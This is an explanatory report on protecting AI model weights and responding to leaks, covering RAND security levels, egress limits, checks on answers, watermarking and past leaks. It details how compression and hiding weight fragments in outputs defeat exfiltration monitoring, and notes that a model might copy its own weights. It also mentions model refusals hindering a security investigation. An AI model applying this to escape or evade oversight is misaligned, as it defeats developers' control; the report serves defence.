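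A thief who steals weights gets one finished model, which can be used at once but becomes outdated as better ones appear. A good training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Anyone who stole this method before it was published could have made each of their later models more useful. But applying a method takes chips, data and skilled engineers, so it is worth a great deal to a state or a large company and almost nothing to a terrorist group that can't sell it.

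Know-how is also harder to guard. A developer can keep terabytes of weights on a few well-protected servers and watch for large transfers, but an important idea may fit into a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 routes for stealing know-how, and the 20 experts they consulted in 2025 worried most about people. Staff reveal information in casual conversations and conference talks, and former employees remember what they worked on. The experts thought even class 1 attackers could exploit some of these weaknesses. A newer danger is that an AI coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may reveal a secret to an employee who was not supposed to see it.

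The intruders who broke into OpenAI and Mistral in 2026 got closer to this kind of secret than to any weights. TeamPCP offered Mistral's code for sale at a price a small company could afford.

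## How are model weights protected, and against whom does the protection hold?

A developer at SL3, the middle of RAND's five security levels, should be able to stop most criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, but a leading intelligence agency could probably still get in. In 2024 RAND published a benchmark for each level, listing the measures its experts considered the minimum. Each level includes the measures of all the levels below it.

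| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it adds in practice |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Limited access to sensitive files, multifactor login, regular software updates, the standard protections of a large cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; encryption keys in a separate system; a log of every sensitive action; outside security reviews |
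| SL3 | Criminal gangs, well-resourced terrorist groups, insiders | A few central stores on dedicated machines; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; approval by several people; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage; limits on outgoing data built into hardware; protection of the weights while the model runs; no phones or other devices nearby; four independent layers |
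| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; hardware and software made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers; eight independent layers |

Two layers of security are independent if breaking one doesn't help an attacker break the other. If an attacker has a 30% chance of breaking each independent layer, the chance of breaking all of them is 9% with two layers, 0.8% with four, and less than 0.01% with eight. Real layers are rarely independent, since one administrator's password may open several of them.

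RAND warns that spending more on one kind of defence does not make up for a gap in another. For example, excellent software security does not stop a spy from walking out with a backup disk.

The measures become much more disruptive as the levels rise. SL1 and SL2 are mostly good practice for any careful company. SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, a developer has to assume that the attacker already has some access, as an employee or through an unreported flaw. At SL4, the developer stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping the service running, so engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault.

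RAND's experts largely agreed on the first two levels. They disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 are therefore much less certain than those for the lower levels.

### The 2026 standard for SL3

In August 2026 RAND expanded its SL3 benchmark into a detailed standard, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, which sets out 262 controls for protecting weights against organised criminals and insiders. A control is a specific requirement that a company can implement and check. RAND adapted the controls from SP 800-53, a NIST catalogue that US government agencies use. One control in the catalogue requires a company to verify a program's cryptographic signature before installing it, and another requires two people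 to approve certain commands.

Using a catalogue that many security teams and auditors already know saves time. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) based *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the highest level, on the same catalogue. They explain that organisations already using the catalogue can easily see which requirements are new.

The 262 controls cover 31 routes of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. In RAND's 2024 estimates, attackers of this class had at least a 40% chance of making progress along 19 of 38 routes. RAND seems to have either lowered its threshold for "highly feasible" or added new routes since then.

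RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. A developer that began on the day of publication would finish between late February and late August 2027. Past progress gives some reason to doubt that companies will move so fast. In May 2024, RAND (2024) named several urgent measures, including central storage of all copies, fewer people with access, and programmes to detect insider threats. It judged that companies could complete them all within a year, though none was yet common. Two and a half years later, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly still at or just below SL3. The work may be harder than RAND thought, or the companies may have prioritised other work.

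RAND also acknowledged in 2024 that a prescriptive framework can draw a company's attention away from its particular weaknesses and towards a checklist. A developer that meets all 262 controls should still expect that a capable state could steal its weights, because SL3 is not meant to prevent that.

### Copies, keys and people

The most basic defence is a register of every copy of the weights. Training produces snapshots, engineers make backups, and a model that serves the public runs on many machines. A thief needs only one copy. If a thief has a 2% chance of getting each of ten copies in a given year, independently, the chance of getting at least one that year is about 18%. RAND treats keeping all copies in a few monitored places as a precondition for many other controls, because a company can't protect copies it has lost track of.

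Encryption at rest scrambles the stored weights, so a stolen disk is useless without the key, a short secret number. The developer keeps the key somewhere else and records who uses it. The protection also depends on the mathematics of the encryption method. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had found weaknesses in some encryption methods. US authorities described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). The companies have not named the methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether the discovery affects how anyone stores weights.

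A chip normally has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, and an intruder who controls the server could copy them at that point. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The manufacturer builds a unique secret identity key into each chip. Before the chip gets any weights, it sends a key server a signed report of the software it is running. The key server releases the decryption key only if the report matches an approved version. The weights stay encrypted until they are inside the chip, which blocks the rest of the computer from reading its memory. If this works, even the server's administrator cannot copy the weights.

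RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked it the fourth most important AI security priority in 2026.

Thiergart and colleagues found that chips now on sale fall short of what SL5 needs. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely partly on the server's main processor to protect memory. Manufacturers also don't promise to prevent physical attacks. Current systems cannot stop an attacker from combining several approved operations into one that leaks data. New security features take years to design into a chip, so AI developers have to press manufacturers for them well in advance.

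A tamper-proof weight module would go further by sealing the weights in a device that takes in questions and gives out answers but has no function for exporting the weights. Banks guard encryption keys with similar devices, called hardware security modules, many of which erase the keys if someone opens the case. Weights are vastly larger than keys and need powerful chips to run, so they would require a new kind of module. In 2024, RAND recommended developing one. Two years later, the experts in Gekker and colleagues' survey ranked it eighth in importance, which suggests it still needs a lot of work.

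None of these protections stops a person who has permission to use the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought this reduction unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. Better software can narrow the disagreement by letting researchers run experiments on a model without being able to read or copy the weights file.

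Two-person approval prevents an employee from moving the weights alone. Suppose that 20 people have access and each has a 0.5% chance per year of deciding to steal the weights or being recruited by a foreign spy agency. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 9.5%, but the chance that at least two do is under 0.5%. If 1,000 people have access, those chances rise to 99% and 96%. Two-person approval therefore works well for a small group but adds little for a very large one, at least if any two members can approve each other's requests. These figures also assume that each person acts independently, and a spy agency that knows about the rule may recruit two people at once.

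### Limits on outgoing data

A model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, so a developer can make theft much slower by limiting how fast data can leave its machines. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could send out a 1-terabyte (trillion-byte) file in about 2.8 hours, perhaps before anyone had looked into the first alarm. At 1 megabyte a second it would take 11.6 days. At 10 kilobytes a second it would take 3.2 years, and the model would be badly out of date by the end.

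A slow transfer also gives the defenders more time to notice the theft. If they have a chance *p* of detecting it each day, the thief's chance of finishing a transfer of *T* days unnoticed is (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a 1% daily chance of detection, a thief would finish an 11.6-day transfer unnoticed 89% of the time. For a 3.2-year transfer, the chance is about one in 110,000.

The lowest workable limit on outgoing data depends on what the machines are for. A research cluster may need to send out very little, while a public service has to send responses to its customers. A service that sends out a terabyte a day averages 11.6 megabytes a second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits, which some thought extremely useful and compatible with normal work and others thought ineffective and very harmful to it.

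Compression weakens the limits. A thief can compress a model further than developers already do, because developers need the smaller version to run well immediately, while a thief can repair it afterwards. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters 16-fold. After repair, its accuracy on a standard knowledge test was 1.6% lower than before compression. They estimate that compression of 16 to 100 times could shorten a theft from months to days. In the example above, 16-fold compression would cut the transfer from 3.2 years to 72 days and raise the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed from one in 110,000 to 48%.

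The upper end of their range is less certain. Measurements on a model with 70 billion parameters suggested that 160-fold compression might be possible, but they compared the compressed weights with the originals and did not show that the model would still work. The 16-fold figure assumes a starting size of about two bytes per weight, the size at which researchers usually publish such models. A file that already uses one byte per weight would shrink only about eightfold to reach the same size.

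A developer can also check the answers that leave its servers. If the developer inspects outgoing traffic, a thief who has taken over a server has to hide pieces of the weights in answers that look normal. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed a way to detect this. A language model picks each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted machine that knows the seed can rerun the request and check whether the model would have given that answer. Small differences between machines sometimes change a token without any tampering, so a thief can hide data only in changes that look like these.

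In a test on a model with 30 billion parameters, this defense limited a thief to less than 0.5% of the outgoing information and made theft more than 200 times slower. Stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends out about 1 TB a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The scheme does not protect against stolen backups or an employee who copies the weights to a disk. Rinberg and colleagues tested it only on models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. They also report a false alarm rate of below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, a difference that would matter a lot to a service with millions of users. But the checks also reveal ordinary server faults, which makes their cost easier to justify.

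The table applies both results to a 1 TB file. It assumes that a thief could otherwise use all the outgoing capacity and that the factors of 16 and 200 would hold for a model of this size.

| Limit on outgoing data | Neither | 16-fold compression | Checks on answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MB/s | 2.8 hours | 10 minutes | 23 days | 1.4 days |
| 1 MB/s | 11.6 days | 17 hours | 6.3 years | 145 days |
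| 10 kB/s | 3.2 years | 72 days | 634 years | 40 years |

Even with the compression, the checks would delay a thief by almost five months at 1 megabyte a second, but at 100 megabytes a second the defenders would have little more than a day to notice the theft.

### Work towards SL4 and SL5

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project, was founded in 2025 to find out what it would take. Thiergart and colleagues produced the task force's first draft in March 2026. Contributors include security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff.

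In the draft, the developer's research network is not connected to any outside network. Within it, "weight enclaves" contain the machines that handle the most sensitive weights. Each enclave is in a single building, runs only approved and signed code, and has a physical limit on how much data can leave. Larger transfers must go on encrypted disks. The buildings follow US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, including shielding to stop eavesdroppers from picking up the equipment's electromagnetic emissions. Only people who have passed the strictest of five levels of vetting can enter without an escort, and even they cannot work alone.

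These rules would change how companies develop models. If the data exchanged in training has to travel by disk, a company may be unable to train one model across several distant data centres. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one delivery a day, but they call this speculative. They have not settled whether long-distance links could be secure enough against a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row. They also know of no reliable way to detect a sophisticated attack hidden in training data brought in from outside.

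A developer cannot isolate a model from the internet while selling access to it online. Full isolation makes more sense for a model that only the company's own staff use, and the draft is mainly meant for a company close to automating its AI research. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an existing Anthropic model that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intended only for internal use. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so SL5 security might be ready just in time or a year late.

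Work on SL4 is more scattered. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, present their checks as a step from SL3 to SL4. Standards for data centre buildings lag behind. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards rarely recommend enough protection against electromagnetic eavesdropping, except at classified sites. NIST has begun work on AI data centres, but its draft mainly analyses the threats and challenges that future guidelines must address, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a note from the law firm Wiley.

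### What OpenAI and Anthropic have now

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the ratings, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, as saying on the record that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". If this is right, the companies' defences should hold against most individual hackers and probably many gangs and insiders, but not against a determined effort by China.

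In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the level required. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Outsiders cannot tell from this which attackers OpenAI could stop.

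The reported ratings cover only these two companies. Google, Meta and xAI could rate higher or lower, though Anthropic's remark about leading developers presumably includes them.

Break-ins provide some independent evidence. In spring 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's online service. This was probably the same breach that gave the Discord group access to Mythos. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody took weights or entered the company's core networks. This is mildly reassuring about the weights, but Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks. Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of weights, which only helps if the company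 notices the intruder before the theft is complete.

Outsiders can check very little else. Stelling and colleagues caution that what companies write in their frameworks may not match what they do. Seven of the twelve frameworks they scored got zero for involving internal auditors. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report.

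What a security rating means depends on details that companies seldom publish, such as who counts as an insider. Developers often run their models in data centres owned by cloud companies, whose technicians may have physical access to the machines but no permission to access the weights. A developer can claim SL3 much more easily if it doesn't count these technicians as insiders.

Some secrecy is justified because a detailed public description of the defences would help thieves. Under RAND's SL4 benchmark, developers keep sensitive details of their weight security confidential. An auditor could still inform the public by inspecting everything and publishing only the level reached, the attackers assumed and the main exceptions. The public now relies on two anonymous sources for roughly the same information.

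### What stronger security costs

Anthropic has given the clearest example of safety and security work delaying model development. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of training for its next leading model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, after dozens had already moved. It had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

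Anthropic has also built highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. That should help protect its methods too, which take up so little data that limits on outgoing data wouldn't stop their theft. RAND has defined five parallel security levels for such know-how and thinks most leading developers may already be taking many of the measures at the lower levels.

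The six-week delay also allowed time for other safety work, so security accounts for only part of it. The delay doesn't show how much SL5 would slow a developer down. The full isolation SL5 calls for would slow research every day, because staff could no longer freely install software, move data or work from home.

### Can a company hold off a leading state alone?

Many security experts think an AI company cannot protect its model weights against states by itself. Gekker and colleagues write that the threat from states is more than any single company can handle. RAND thought in 2024 that standard products and practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and that reaching SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies. Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centres and supply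 chains take years to build, while AI companies still operate like ordinary technology firms.

Money is probably not the main obstacle to a company defending its weights against a foreign state. RAND's largest class of operation costs up to $1 billion, and companies that spend billions on training could match that. But they lack secret intelligence about how foreign agencies work, the state's powers to investigate job applicants, and any way to punish a foreign government. The claim that companies need government help is strongest for a model that serves the public over the internet. It is weaker for an isolated model with a few dozen users, where a company can remove many of the routes of attack alone. Even there, a patient agency could try to place or recruit an employee, which is the kind of attack a company is least able to prevent.

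Governments could supply some of what is missing. Rosen wants American agencies to share classified threat assessments and specialist skills with AI companies. Thiergart and colleagues think their five levels of vetting are the best private companies can do, but are unsure whether that is enough without the government. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national effort to reach the top security level.

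Government help in protecting model weights has limits. Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a huge number of secret documents from the NSA in 2013, so even the strictest official vetting does not rule out insider theft. A government that helps guard the weights also comes closer to having access to them, which will worry anyone who fears that government would misuse them.

Deterrence is meant to make states unwilling to steal model weights. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national deterrence strategy first in importance, ahead of every technical measure. But a victim can retaliate only if it discovers the theft and can show who was responsible. Brown and colleagues tested a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that lets the owner recognise a stolen copy, and found that it needed few resources and was reasonably robust. The watermark would help if the thief published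 or sold the model, but not if a state ran the copy on secret computers, where nobody could check for it. Deterrence seems more promising against sabotage, which a victim is more likely to notice.

A country could also accept slower research in return for better security. According to Mathur, Amodei puts the lead of American models over Chinese ones at six to 12 months. Suppose the lead is nine months, or 39 weeks, and a theft would wipe it out. If the chance of theft is 50%, the expected lead is 19.5 weeks. A six-week delay would shorten the lead to 33 weeks, but would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of theft to below about 41%. If the chance was only 10% without the delay, the expected lead is already about 35 weeks, and even perfect security would not make up for the lost time. The case for slowing down depends heavily on how likely a theft is, and nobody outside the intelligence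 agencies has much evidence about that. The calculation also ignores other reasons to prevent theft, such as keeping the model away from criminals.

Companies have less reason to slow down for security than the country does. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so one that pauses for six weeks may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. The whole country, however, shares the benefit of better security. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that AI companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

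## What can be done after a copy of a model has leaked?

If the reported security ratings are right, a capable state could probably copy the weights of OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models, so both companies need a plan for what they would do next. They have little precedent to draw on. In the two best-known leaks, of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, the developer had chosen to share the weights with a limited group. Neither company could undo the leak, and one made little effort to do so.

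### LLaMA and Miqu

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link used BitTorrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from each other's computers, so Meta had no central server to shut down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that someone asked Meta to add the link to its page on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

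A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that the company still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all" because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it.

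Meta also asked websites to remove copies. In a copyright notice dated 20 March, 17 days after the leak, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to take down a project that helped people download the weights. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 copies of the project. A Hugging Face employee posting as osanseviero announced in *Legal issue(s)* that Meta had requested a removal, and asked both sides to explain their positions in public. The requests made LLaMA a little harder to find, but they did not affect the torrent or the copies on people's own computers.

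In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how many researchers had received LLaMA's weights, what Meta had done to track copies and misuse, and whether it had considered offering the model through an API instead. They thought Meta should have expected the leak and did not appear to have meaningfully assessed the risks. They cited only mild misuse. LLaMA had written Tinder profiles and, unlike ChatGPT, would draft a message in which a fraudster poses as someone's son and asks for money. About a week later, VentureBeat relayed a report that Meta was preparing to make the next version available for commercial use.

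The Mistral leak began around 28 January 2024, when a user called Miqu Dev posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. People suspected that the model was Mistral's because it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, VentureBeat reported. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old model. According to The Decoder, the leaked model matched or beat Mistral's strongest open-weight model in most early tests by users.

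Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not publicly demand that Hugging Face remove the model. The files were still online when VentureBeat wrote about them. His response was reasonable for the leak of an old model, because Mistral already had better models on the way and a legal fight would have drawn more attention to the files.

It would be a poor response to the leak of a leading closed model in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a thief, unlike a legitimate developer, has no reputation or business to protect and so has less reason to use the model safely.

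Anthropic tried a much larger takedown in spring 2026, after leaking source code rather than weights. On 31 March it accidentally published about 500,000 lines of code for its programming tool, Claude Code. Within hours, people copied the code across GitHub, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Counters Massive Code Leak With 8,000 Copyright Takedowns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's copyright notice affected about 8,100 repositories, including legitimate copies of material the company had made public, and that Anthropic withdrew most of the notice. One programmer used AI tools to rewrite the leaked code in other programming languages so that it would stay available, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026). Someone with leaked weights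 could similarly distill them into a new model, which would no longer match the file the developer was looking for.

### From the first alarm to the first warning

Published advice covers only parts of a response to leaked weights. Past leaks and ordinary security practice have to fill the gaps.

**Detecting the copying.** Rinberg and colleagues, who designed the checks on outgoing answers, treat each alarm as a probability of theft, not proof. If a check wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, a service that ran a million checks a day would get about 100 false alarms, and it could not shut down for each one. They suggest starting with a small step, such as limiting how much data the suspicious user can receive. If related alarms come from several separate systems, the developer should bring in its incident response team and start identifying who is responsible.

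The first sign may also come from outside the developer. A tip alerted Anthropic to the data-labelling breach in 2026, and users were the first to connect Miqu with Mistral. It therefore seems sensible for a developer to have a contact point for such reports that somebody reads at night and at weekends.

**The developer should confirm which version leaked.** No source here sets out how to do this, but the methods are fairly obvious. If the copy is public, the developer can download it and compare it with its stored versions. An exact copy has the same hash (a short code calculated from the whole file) as the stored version. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so for a compressed or retrained copy the developer has to compare the weights themselves. If the copy is not public, staff have to rely on transfer logs and the register of copies.

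Which version leaked matters because an early snapshot may not have been trained to refuse harmful requests, and because test results for one version may not apply to another.

Gekker and colleagues write that a developer can contain an incident by isolating the servers that run the model, revoking access to the API, freezing fine-tuning or going back to an earlier version that it knows to be safe. These measures can prevent a second theft or stop customers from using a model that someone has tampered with, but they don't affect a copy that has already leaked.

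If the weights are still being transferred out, the developer should stop the transfer before investigating, because part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole. Security teams sometimes let an intruder continue so that they can learn more, but that looks like a mistake in this case. Once the transfer has stopped, the developer should save the logs, replace all keys and passwords, and investigate. If the model itself copied the weights, it may still be running on the developer's own machines.

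**The developer can tell the government and other developers.** Gekker and colleagues recommend setting up channels for this in advance, with rules about who may see what. They suggest building on existing bodies, such as the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. They say companies should be able to send early warnings without revealing details of their models, and should send them quickly even if the information is incomplete. Gekker and colleagues also suggest legal protection for companies that report in good faith, since a developer may otherwise keep quiet for fear of lawsuits. They add that the sharing system would itself need strong security, because a break-in could make it do more harm than good.

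Other developers need to hear about a leak early because the same intruder may be inside their networks too. This is an inference, but the TeamPCP campaign, which reached both Mistral and OpenAI, supports it. Some laws also set deadlines for telling the authorities.

**The developer can ask hosts and cloud companies to remove or refuse the copy.** The precedents suggest that this works only if very few copies exist. Suppose the developer has a 95% chance of finding and removing each copy, independently of the others. Its chance of removing all of them is about 86% if there are three copies and about 0.6% if there are 100.

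A leaked 2026 model would be harder to download and run than Meta's LLaMA was, because it would be larger. At two bytes per weight, the largest LLaMA model took up about 130 gigabytes, which takes about three hours to download at 100 megabits a second. A 1-terabyte file takes about 22 hours, and running a model of that size requires a server that few people own. Most users would have to rent computers, so a handful of cloud companies could make the model much harder to use by refusing to run it. But customers can hide the file by encrypting or compressing it, and many would object if cloud companies searched their data. Lawyers also dispute whether copyright covers weights at all. Developers could agree with the main hosts on the legal basis for takedowns before a leak happens, and Anthropic's experience suggests that they should keep their takedown notices narrow.

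A developer can use a watermark to trace where a leaked copy came from. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit message in one layer of a model, which is enough to record the time and the data centre or server. Computing the mark took a tenth of a second. They then retrained the model on 1.2 million tokens of text and could still read the whole message. A developer that shares weights with partners could presumably mark each partner's copy differently, and so identify which partner had lost a leaked copy.

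Brown and colleagues did not test whether a thief could remove the watermark on purpose. They also tested it against only light retraining. To repair a heavily compressed model in the same study, they used a billion tokens, about 800 times as many, so it is unclear whether the watermark would survive the kind of theft they describe. Even a perfect watermark would only help the developer fix the security flaw and take someone to court.

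**The developer can warn the people most exposed.** Identifying them after the leak would take weeks, but the developer can prepare a list beforehand from its red team's results. This step and the choices in the table below are inferences from the earlier evidence on red teaming.

| What the red team found with the safeguards off | Whom to warn first | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds and exploits unknown software flaws | Makers of the affected software; hospitals, banks, power and water companies | Patch the flaws that the model has already found |
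| The model gives beginners useful help with biological weapons | Health and security agencies; companies that make DNA to order | Tighten checks on orders and customers |
| The model is unusually good at impersonating people | Banks, phone companies, the public | Add checks before large payments and password resets |
| The model can do no more harm than existing open-weight models | Customers and investors | Treat the leak mainly as a commercial theft |

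If a model belongs in several rows, the fastest danger should probably be dealt with first. Criminals could start using a hacking model within hours of getting it to run, while a biological weapon would take much longer to make. But biological defences also take longer to put in place, so work on them has to start before the software is fixed.

The red team's list of unpatched flaws, with notes on how the model exploited them, would be almost as useful to a thief as the weights. The developer should keep it on a separate system, so that an intruder who reaches the weights cannot also reach the list.

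### When there are too many copies to remove

Once a leaked model has been shared publicly for a few days, the developer is unlikely to gain much by hunting for copies. It can do more good by helping to make the model less useful to attackers.

If the leaked model is good at hacking, defenders can use the developer's copy to find and fix flaws before others find them with the leaked one. The developer also has far more computers. A gang that rents ten servers, each running 50 AI agents, has 500 agents looking for flaws. If the developer lends defenders 1,000 such servers, they have 50,000. These numbers overstate the defenders' advantage, because the gang needs only one good flaw, and a patch protects only those who install it.

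After a model leak, helping slow organisations to update their systems may do as much good as finding more flaws. A leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency illustrates why. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tools, which included an exploit for Windows. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw a month earlier. In May the WannaCry ransomware used the exploit to infect hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners had not installed the patch, and disrupted hospitals across England.

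Laboratories often order custom DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks are useful after a leak because biology has no equivalent of a software patch. The developer could tell the companies, in confidence, what kinds of orders the model had recommended in red-team tests. Screening helps only if most suppliers do it, and it might miss a new design that resembles no known dangerous sequence. But it works whichever model someone used, including an open-weight one.

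Defenders also need models at least as good as the leaked one, without the refusals that hindered Hugging Face's investigation in July 2026. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme only after the break-in, ITPro reported. Such refusals would be more serious after a leak, because the attackers' copy would not refuse anything. A developer could vet hospitals, utilities and software makers in advance, so that it can lift their restrictions within hours. It should probably keep the filters for everyone else, because most would-be criminals will not have managed to get the leaked model running.

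### An invented case

Suppose a developer has a closed model with a trillion parameters, stored in 1 terabyte, that is very good at hacking. Before launch, the red team ran it with the safeguards off on 200 widely used programs, and it found serious flaws in 60 of them. The makers of those programs have since fixed 45. The developer keeps details of the flaws in the other 15 on a separate system, along with phone numbers and draft warnings.

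*The first hour.* At two o'clock on a Saturday morning, an alarm shows a server sending 100 megabytes a second to an unknown address. The engineer on duty has standing permission to disconnect any server, and disconnects this one 30 minutes after the transfer began. By then the thief has copied 180 gigabytes, only 18% of the model file, so the staff hope the thief has nothing usable.

*The first day.* By breakfast, investigators have found that the intruder compressed the weights before sending them. The complete model fitted into 125 gigabytes and was out within the first 21 minutes. The rest of the data sent was software for running it. The developer replaces its keys and passwords, saves its logs, and tells the government and other leading developers how the intruder got in. Staff phone the makers of the 15 unpatched programs and offer them engineers and free use of the model. The company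 doesn't announce the leak publicly yet, because nobody has published the copy and users could do little about it until the patches are ready.

Nine of the 15 flaws have patches by Wednesday of the first week, when someone posts the model on a public forum. The developer downloads the file and reads the watermark, which matches the server from Saturday's alarm. It announces the leak the same day, asks the large hosts to remove the file, and gives cloud companies a way to recognise it. It also lifts the cyber restrictions for several hundred hospitals, utilities and software makers that it vetted before launch. Removing the file from the large hosts keeps casual users away, but torrents are already circulating.

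In the first month, strangers repair most of the damage that compression did to the model, then train away its refusals. Criminals use it mainly against organisations that have not installed the new patches. The developer stops chasing individual copies and reassigns those staff to help defenders. It runs its own undamaged model on thousands of other programs and reports the security flaws it finds.

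In the third month, all 15 programs have patches, but many hospitals own old equipment that can't take them, so they disconnect it from the internet. New open-weight models are getting closer to the leaked one, so the leak matters less each month. The developer publishes an account of what went wrong. One lesson is that compressing the weights should have set off an alarm before any data left.

Preparation before launch matters most in this story. Without the list of 15 flaws, the developer would have spent the first week testing its own model to find out whom to warn. Needing to wake a manager first would have made no difference here, because the compressed copy was gone in 21 minutes. But if outgoing data had been limited to 1 megabyte a second, the transfer would have taken about 35 hours, and a quick disconnection would have prevented the leak.

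### A theft that stays secret

A state that stole the same model would probably keep it to itself, since publishing it would give rivals the same advantage. The developer would have no file to compare, no watermark to read and no host to contact. Its only evidence of the theft might be a few odd log entries or a hint from an intelligence agency.

If a state kept its copy of the model secret, ordinary criminals would not get it, so there would be less reason to expect a wave of fraud or ransomware. But a state has far more computers than they do and could use the model against government networks, defence companies, power grids or critics living abroad. The critics and the people who run these organisations and systems are the ones to warn first, and many of them are hard to reach without the government's help.

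The government may also want the developer to keep the theft secret, because a public statement could reveal how an agency learned of it or end the agency's chance to watch the intruder. Secrecy conflicts with the duty to warn people at risk. The developer and the government can often avoid this conflict by getting flaws fixed without explaining the urgency, because a software company doesn't need to know about the theft to patch its product.

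Patching software flaws that the model could find makes sense even if the developer is unsure that a theft took place, because someone else may find them with a different model. Expensive or hostile steps, such as sanctions against the suspected state, need much better evidence.

A stolen copy that is first kept secret may later become public. Even the NSA failed to keep its hacking tools secret, as the Shadow Brokers episode shows, and a stolen model could leak from a foreign agency in the same way. The developer should therefore finish preparing for a public leak even if the first leak seems contained.

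### Missing playbooks

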